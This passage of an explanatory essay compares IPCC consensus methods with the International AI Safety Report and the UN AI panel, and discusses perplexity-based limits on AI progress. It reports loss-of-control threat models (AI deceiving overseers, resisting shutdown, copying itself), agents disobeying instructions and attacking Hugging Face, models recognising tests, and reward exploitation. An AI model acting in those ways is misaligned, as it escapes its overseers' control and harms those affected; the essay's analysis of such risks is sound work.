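| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

The probability bands overlap, so anything very likely is also likely. When authors don't know how likely something is, they may not write "about as likely as not" and should instead describe the evidence and agreement without giving a probability. Many forecasters of AI catastrophe don't have this option, because they answer surveys in which the response is a percentage, and even those with little basis for a number give one.

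In *Climate Change 2021*, the summary of that year's physical science report, Allan, Arias and colleagues (2021) call it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. The guidance allows such a plain statement of fact when the evidence is overwhelming. For the amount of warming, they give a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C by the 2010s, which leaves up to one chance in three that the true figure lies outside it.

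The IPCC is more guarded about ice sheets. It finds it very likely that human influence has contributed to the surface melting of Greenland over the past two decades. For Antarctica, it reports only "limited evidence, with medium agreement" that human influence has contributed to the loss of ice, and gives no probability. Satellites show that Antarctica is losing ice, but scientists don't have enough evidence about the cause, so the lack of a probability does not mean that human influence is unlikely.

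The scales are hard to use well. Skea quotes a 2014 sentence that describes countries' pledges as "not consistent with" certain paths that are "at least about as likely as not" to keep warming below 2°C. Few ministers probably understood it on first reading. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed IPCC authors and found that physical scientists knew the guidance better than other experts and followed it more often. The probabilities authors attached to the terms only partly matched the official bands.

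Readers can also overestimate the chance that several findings are all true. If three independent findings each have a probability of 66 per cent, the chance that all three are true is about 29 per cent, which is "unlikely" on the same scale. Under the guidance, authors should therefore judge a cause and its effect separately. Carlsmith similarly gave each step towards an AI catastrophe its own probability, but with far less evidence for the numbers.

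### Counting papers

IPCC authors judge agreement by reading the research, but other people have tried to measure it by counting papers. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts from 1993 to 2003, found by searching for "global climate change". In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004), she reported that three quarters accepted, openly or by implication, that people were causing most of the recent warming. The rest dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position. She found none that disagreed. The social anthropologist Benny Peiser said he had found 34 that rejected or doubted the consensus, but he later withdrew most of that claim.

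John Cook and colleagues (2013) did a larger count in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*. Volunteers rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. About 32.6 per cent endorsed human-caused warming, 0.7 per cent rejected it, 0.3 per cent were uncertain and 66.4 per cent took no position. The well-known figure of 97 per cent is the share of endorsements among abstracts that took a position:

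32.6 ÷ (32.6 + 0.7 + 0.3) = 97%

Critics objected to leaving out two thirds of the sample. But researchers rarely use an abstract to restate what their readers already accept, and when Cook and colleagues asked authors to rate their own full papers, the figure was again 97 per cent. David Legates and colleagues objected that only 41 of the abstracts said explicitly that people had caused most of the warming. This is a fair criticism of how loosely the volunteers defined endorsement, although far fewer abstracts said explicitly that people had caused less than half. The economist Richard Tol, who had no doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supported human-caused warming, found the ratings inconsistent and put the true figure nearer 91 per cent. Cook and colleagues replied that he had assumed about 300 rejecting abstracts that nobody could find.

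In *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change in the peer-reviewed scientific literature* (2021), Mark Lynas and colleagues examined a random sample of 3,000 papers published since 2012 and found four that were sceptical. Their main figure counts papers that state no position as part of the consensus, which is too generous, since a paper may state no position for many reasons. The consensus was still above 99 per cent when they excluded those papers.

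A more serious weakness of all three counts is that a study may count as an endorsement when it takes human-caused warming for granted without testing it, as a study of drought-resistant wheat might. Miller's conditions for a knowledge-based consensus require varied evidence as well as agreement, and that evidence comes from work on forcing, ocean heat and attribution. The counts help a voter or a judge who wants to know whether a doubter speaks for many scientists. They don't measure agreement on climate damage or the collapse of ice sheets, because they covered only the cause of warming.

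### The charge of excessive caution

*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer et al., 2007) argued that people who must agree on a text may leave out whatever they can't agree on. Its main example was sea level. Earlier that year the IPCC had projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range excluded any future acceleration of ice flow into the sea, because the models could not simulate it and the IPCC's authors had no agreed way to estimate it. The IPCC said so and added that larger values were possible, but a hurried reader could easily take 59 centimetres for the maximum.

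Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argued that the problem was wider. They reviewed comparisons of projections with later observations and found that scientists had underestimated several important changes and overestimated less often. They called this habit "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it to scientists' respect for restraint and dispassion. Scientists may lose more standing for predicting a disaster that doesn't happen than for failing to predict one that does.

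Some evidence suggests that the IPCC has also erred towards alarm. In its 1990 report, it expected the world to warm by about 0.3°C a decade if emissions continued unchecked. The actual rate since then has been closer to 0.2°C, partly because the ozone treaty cut CFCs, which are also greenhouse gases. The IPCC also expected the sea to rise about 20 centimetres by 2030, or roughly 5 millimetres a year, but between 2006 and 2018 it rose 3.7 millimetres a year. The IPCC's most embarrassing mistake was in its 2007 report on impacts, which said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. There was almost no evidence for the claim, and two rounds of review failed to remove it. The IPCC adopted a procedure for handling errors after an outside inquiry in 2010.

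The charge is therefore convincing for ice sheets but weak as a general claim about climate science. The IPCC has also partly answered it. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that authors write down their own estimates before any discussion. They also ask authors to report unlikely outcomes that would do great harm. The IPCC did so in 2021, when it warned of a sea level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and gave a figure of 5 metres for 2150. It attached no probability to either figure, so a city can use them to test a sea wall design but not to calculate an expected loss.

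The right amount of caution depends on how the evidence will be used. The guidance notes that authors can word a finding to avoid either false alarms or missed dangers, and that the choice affects which information they emphasise. A court enforcing a duty needs findings that will withstand legal challenge, so it benefits from a panel that avoids false alarms. A government deciding whether it has a duty at all needs to know about dangers that are plausible but unproven. Bommasani points out that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, which consensus tends to play down.

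### Disputes over the seventh assessment

Governments have not agreed when to publish the IPCC's next three main reports, on physical science, impacts and ways to cut emissions. In Addis Ababa in October 2026, they failed to agree for the sixth time and also left the budget unsettled, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The argument is about the next global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at a summit in late 2028.

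Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, as Basu (2026) reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*. They say that more time would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of reviewing and let more countries take part.

The practical argument for a later timetable has some merit, although oil-exporting countries also have an obvious interest in delay. Bomzan (2026) notes in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* that the IPCC chose the authors only in August 2025 and that the technical part of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Even under the two fastest of the four timetables that governments discussed, the physical science report would appear in April or May 2028 and the other two reports between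 July and October, after the technical work ends and just before the summit.

Governments can weaken an IPCC assessment through its timetable and budget without disputing its findings. On 4 December 2026 they agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off a decision on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Skea had warned that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted more time have got it without a vote. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, said that work could continue, but "under very difficult conditions". The United States is also leaving the panel.

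### Conditions the method relied on

The IPCC does no research of its own, so it needs a mature literature to assess. It also needs several reasonably independent models, because agreement between copies of one model would be weak evidence. Climate models share some code and assumptions, but separate teams build them and can test them against observations.

The reports on cutting emissions meet these conditions less well. They rely on scenarios of how economies and energy systems might change, and Skea lists several weaknesses, including heavy dependence on a few models and teams. For the 2022 report, authors had only seven weeks between the deadline for new scenarios and the submission of the final draft. These reports go through the same review procedure as the physical science reports, but review can't make up for the lack of varied evidence.

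Public data let doubters check the results. The physicist Richard Muller distrusted the established temperature records, so he assembled a team to reanalyse measurements from weather stations around the world. In 2011 they reported almost the same warming as in those records. Because Muller had expected to find errors, his result persuaded some people whom another IPCC report would not have.

The method also relied on studying something that changes slowly. The physics stayed the same, so scientists could build on earlier reports as the IPCC went from calling human influence on the climate "discernible" in 1995 to expressing very high confidence in it in 2007 and calling it "unequivocal" in 2021. A paper accepted in February 2021 just missed the deadline for that year's report and will have to wait until at least April 2028 for the next one. The delay does little harm in climate physics,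 but test results for AI models go out of date much sooner.

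## What the AI assessment panels have done and can do

Two groups of experts now assess AI for governments, and both work much faster than the IPCC. The International AI Safety Report has appeared twice since January 2025, and a United Nations panel released a preliminary report in July 2026. Both groups warn that people could lose control of advanced AI systems, but neither estimates how likely this is.

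### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit in Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it and has final responsibility for the text. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel. The published list of nominating countries and organisations includes China, Saudi Arabia and the European Union, but not the United States.

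The advisers could comment on drafts, but the writers had full control over the contents. Reviewers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies also commented. The writers made no policy recommendations.

Bengio and colleagues wrote the International AI Safety Report for governments that risk either acting too early or waiting too long, a problem known as the evidence dilemma. It arises because AI systems change within months, and researchers take longer to find out how the changes affect society. The dilemma is worst where scientists know least, so the second edition concentrates on dangers from the most advanced systems and leaves out subjects such as bias and copyright.

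According to the writers, loss of control would require three things together. An AI system would need the ability to escape human control, which includes deceiving its overseers, carrying out long plans and resisting shutdown. It would also need a tendency to use that ability harmfully, either because someone told it to or because training had given it aims nobody intended. And people would have to deploy it where it could do damage, for instance with access to cloud computers where it could run copies of itself. The same model would have far fewer opportunities to do damage if it only answered customers' questions in a chat window.

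Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of late 2025 lacked the necessary abilities but were getting better at several of them. They report that some experts think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others think AI systems will never become capable enough, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute this disagreement to different expectations about future systems' abilities, behaviour and uses.

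This helps a reader see what kind of evidence could change an expert's mind, but it doesn't show how many experts hold each view or how far apart they are. Someone who calls extinction implausible could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million. The writers had some reason to leave out numbers, since IPCC authors also give no probability when they cannot estimate one. But they did include forecasts of AI capabilities made with the Forecasting Research Institute, whose tournament had already produced estimates of extinction risk. They could have printed those estimates as a record of what people believe, without endorsing any of them.

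The report also aged quickly. It uses evidence published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, half an hour would become 1.6 to 4 hours in a year, so the report's description of current abilities would be out of date before the next edition replaced it.

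### The United Nations panel

In 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments discuss what to do about the panel's findings. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote and that Denmark's representative, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus.

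That consensus had ended by the time the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in early 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

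The United States government opposes the panel, but two of the 40 members are American, because members do not represent their governments. Its vote against the panel still matters, because the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and its government is better placed than any other to obtain information from the leading companies.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, less than five months after the members' terms began. At a UN briefing that day, Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said its members had written the report in about a month and a half.

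The panel found that people lack reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems. Scientists cannot guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and evidence of agents disobeying is accumulating. The panel warned that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and slower-improving safeguards "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but "may" could mean almost any probability. The attack on Hugging Face later that month was a more serious case of disobedience than the panel's laboratory examples, but it came too late for the report.

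In a United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio said that scientists cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. A sceptic could answer that scientists can't guarantee this for many other technologies either, so the lack of a guarantee is weak evidence of danger. The panel's observation that AI agents already break rules is stronger evidence, though it concerns only the early steps towards a catastrophe.

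On the economy, the panel was much more willing to use numbers. It reported forecasts of AI's effects that differ by a factor of ten, and experts' median estimate that by 2030 AI would add about 1.2 per cent a year to productivity growth in the United States. It explained that most of the disagreement was about how the economy would respond to a given rate of AI progress, rather than the rate itself. It could have presented estimates of catastrophe in the same way, with the range, the median for each group and the reasons people differ.

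Near the end, the panel lists subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains in particular tasks will raise the output of whole economies
- the effects of AI on jobs
- how far AI helps people outside governments to make biological and chemical weapons
- AI's use of energy, water and minerals
- the effects of the worldwide supply chain for AI
- how well existing rules and other governance measures work
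- how AI affects people's independence and, over time, whole societies

Loss of control is missing from this list, although the panel describes it elsewhere as an unsolved problem. The entries are only examples, so the members may not have meant anything by the omission. Still, a minister looking here for the main gaps in the evidence could easily miss the one that matters most for the survival of future generations.

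The panel also had to leave out military AI because the General Assembly limited the panel's work to civilian uses. This is a serious gap in an assessment of catastrophic risk. Armed forces have reasons to build systems that can deceive an opponent and keep working under attack, and both abilities would make loss of control more dangerous. The boundary between civilian and military AI is hard to draw, as the panel's discussion of cyber security shows. The AI model that found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system could help a company repair its software or help an army attack an opponent's software.

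### How the panels differ from the IPCC

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Several hundred scientists for each main report | More than 30 writers under one chair | 40 members |
| Governments' role | Nominate authors and approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers who comment on drafts | Appoint members but do not approve the text |
| Time taken | Three and a half years from choosing authors to approving the 2021 summary | About a year between editions | Under five months for the preliminary report |
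| Evidence | Published research, much of it based on public data | Published research, with comments from companies | Published research and companies' own reports |
| Uncertainty | Fixed scales for confidence and likelihood | Ordinary words and some capability forecasts | Ordinary words and some economic forecasts |

The AI panels can work faster and more freely largely because they don't ask governments to approve their texts. If the UN panel had needed line-by-line approval, the United States and China could each have tried to remove findings about their own companies, and the report would probably not have been ready by July. But governments have less reason to accept a text they did not approve. The German government could not easily reject the IPCC's findings in court, whereas a government facing a lawsuit over AI could point out that the UN panel speaks for neither the UN nor any member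 state.

The panel's warnings could still have some legal use. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments at the launch that "we can no longer say we did not know", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Under the International Court of Justice's climate opinion, states must respond to plausible signs of danger. A lawyer could present the panel's report as such a sign, even though it gives no probabilities and no government has approved it.

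Guterres also told governments "Do not wait", which was his own advice and not the panel's. When a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to test new models, Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise its work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Separating evidence from policy advice is sensible, but it is hard for the public to see the separation when Guterres, who recommended the panel's members, gives policy advice at the launch of their report.

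Access to data is a bigger problem for AI than for climate science. Doubters can reanalyse the public temperature record, as Richard Muller did. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, and they design most of the safety tests for their own systems. The United Nations panel found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which independent organisations assess, and concluded that confidence in AI safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Some newer methods examine a model's internal calculations for signs of dishonesty, so only people with access to those calculations can use them.

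The IPCC's likelihood scale would not solve the panels' difficulty with uncertainty. Its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything up to 1 per cent. That includes both the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent for extinction by 2100 and Thorstad's estimate of one in five million by 2070, although the first is 19,000 times the second. Using no label would be better than using one that makes a one in 260 chance of extinction sound reassuring.

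The IPCC's confidence scale, which rates evidence and agreement separately, is more promising. A panel could report robust evidence and high agreement that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, but limited evidence and low agreement about whether a system could permanently disempower humanity. Ministers would learn which parts of the argument were well supported, without getting a probability nobody can defend.

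### Proposals for reaching consensus, and doubts about them

In 2024 researchers from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Oxford Martin School and elsewhere proposed that the UN run a broad process for assessing AI, with political support from many countries, while independent scientists continue a narrower assessment of advanced AI. Governments have ended up with roughly this arrangement.

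The two groups are less separate than the proposal suggests. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and two computer scientists on the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report for several findings, including the evidence dilemma. Outsiders should therefore not treat agreement between the two as two independent opinions.

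Rishi Bommasani, one of the Safety Report's writers, wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to organise a search for consensus modelled on the IPCC. He argues that AI has ways of producing and summarising evidence but no established way of finding out what researchers agree on. A conference could draw on many more researchers than a panel of 40 and would depend less on governments.

But people who publish at such conferences gave inconsistent answers about extinction in the 2023 survey. Discussion might improve their answers, although it changed few minds in the 2022 tournament. Bommasani's idea is more promising for questions on which researchers already share evidence, such as how well a particular safety test works. Starting with those questions would also show whether the procedure works before anyone applied it to extinction.

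A panel that tries too hard to agree can hide disagreement. Ressa called the UN report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and said it contained the minimum that all the members agreed on. The report itself states only that the members broadly agree and that nobody is expected to endorse every point. Readers can't tell which findings some members would have stated more strongly and which ones others doubted.

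The minimum that panel members can agree on can be enough to show that governments have a duty to investigate. It is a poor guide to how much protection to build, because members who cannot agree on the worst plausible outcomes may leave them out, as the IPCC did with faster ice flow in 2007. Sceptical members, on the other hand, could object that a warning of catastrophe with no probability attached sounds more alarming than they intended.

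The United Kingdom's representative urged the UN panel's members to agree on how to handle differences of opinion and to publish the procedure, which would be worth doing before the next report. The IPCC lets a government record an objection in a footnote, and AI panel members could similarly record short statements of dissent. These would make the panel look less united but make its agreement on other points easier to believe.

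Panels can also come under pressure from the governments and companies they depend on. Governments choose the members of the UN panel, and Ukraine's objection shows how quickly a nominee's employer can become an issue. Companies decide what outsiders may see. A panel that needed repeated access to the same few companies might worry, as METR's investigators did, about discouraging those companies from inviting outsiders again. Members could reduce the danger by publishing their financial interests and the terms on which a company gave them data.

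### The search for a shared measure

AI has no shared quantity like the tonnes of carbon dioxide in a carbon budget, but perplexity might serve some of the same purposes. It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies use it to compare their models (Pachocki, 2026).

Language models predict text one small piece, or token, at a time. If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. The general formula is

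perplexity = e^(average of −ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Researchers usually quote the exponent, which they call the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. The German news site KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

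Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they help competitors judge the company's progress. He wants companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps predict how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

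The first is that loss reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which they reward the model for things like solving problems and writing working code, and this can make it far more capable without changing the loss of the underlying model. A Japanese summary of the exchange, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives these figures for four OpenAI models, with a capability index that Anthropic uses:

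| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable.

Kaplan also objected that companies could change their loss by adjusting how they train a model or format the test, and that a limit on loss would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. During reinforcement learning, a system can learn to exploit a badly designed reward, so a limit meant to reduce the danger might push companies towards the methods most likely to produce unintended aims.

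In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, the researcher Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress, using open-weight models, which anyone can download. He estimated that scores on a broad capability index rose 52 per cent as fast among reasoning models of equal perplexity as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a likely range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading companies' models follow the same pattern, such a limit could at best halve the speed of progress.

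Ivanov thinks this is far from certain. His data also come from a period without limits, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably spend more on everything else. Even so, halving the speed of progress would double the time for safety research between one level of capability and the next. Someone who wanted more time might accept a limit that allowed some progress, provided it did not lead companies to use more dangerous training methods.

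Companies are also hard to compare because each measures loss on its own internal computer code. Outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves. Keeping test material private makes sense, since models can memorise published answers. An independent body could make the figures comparable by keeping a secret test for all companies to use, but the figures would still not include the effects of reinforcement learning.

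The United Nations panel wants evaluators to assess an AI system as people use it, including its tools, surroundings and users. Perplexity measures none of these. An agent with internet access and a thousand collaborators can do things that the underlying model cannot do alone, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed.

A broader index would have problems too. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps. A rise of 1°C is the same amount of warming whether it starts at 10 or 30°C, but nobody knows whether going from 130 to 140 on a capability index is the same improvement as going from 140 to 150. Such an index alone therefore can't show whether AI progress is speeding up. A limit based on the index could still work, because a company only needs to know whether its model scores above or below it.

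Even a perfect measure of capability would not work like a carbon budget. The losses of two companies' models do not add up to a worldwide total, and no one has a number like 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that converts capability into harm. A very capable system might be safe if its developers could control it, while a weaker one might be unsafe if it had access to a power grid. Governments could limit capability as a precaution, but they could not calculate how much more capability a chosen level of risk would allow.

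Kaplan proposed using several measures together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and offered to share data with OpenAI and others. Combining measures is closer to what a regulator would need, though it raises the new problem of what to do when they disagree. Companies with a commercial interest in the answer should not decide alone.

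### What the panels could do next

A panel could help by reporting disagreement more exactly. It could ask experts with different views for the probability of a precisely defined catastrophe, and publish each group's answers and reasons. It could also ask separately what AI systems can do, how they behave and where people will use them. If two groups agreed that AI would soon be able to evade monitoring but disagreed about whether it would try, governments would know that research on AI behaviour was more urgent than another survey about extinction.

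The definitions need work first, because recent surveys have used "catastrophe" for events ranging from $100 billion in losses to the death of a tenth of humanity. If a panel chose three or four standard definitions and survey organisers adopted them, readers could at least compare answers from one year to the next. The IPCC did something similar when it standardised the meaning of "likely", though many readers still misunderstand the word.

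Better incident records would also help. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep databases of AI incidents, and the European Union will require some companies to report serious ones. To estimate how often incidents occur, researchers also need figures on uneventful runs, which usually only the companies have. The UN panel could request these figures and name the companies that refuse. It might get little information at first, but legislators would learn which data companies will not share voluntarily.

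Neither panel can make up for missing evidence. Bengio and colleagues found that researchers can't yet reliably tell whether today's early signs of dangerous behaviour will grow into a risk of losing control. They also could not say at what point an AI system would become dangerous enough to justify compulsory safeguards. Adding experts to a panel would not answer either question, and scientists alone can't decide how much risk governments may accept on behalf of people not yet born.

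The UN panel expects to publish its first full report in 2027, and it can issue shorter briefs on single subjects in the meantime. Its announced subjects include the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of AI rules and the use of AI in courts and financial markets. The panel has left the list open, and loss of control over AI would be a good addition, because the evidence on it is changing too quickly for a yearly report to keep up with.
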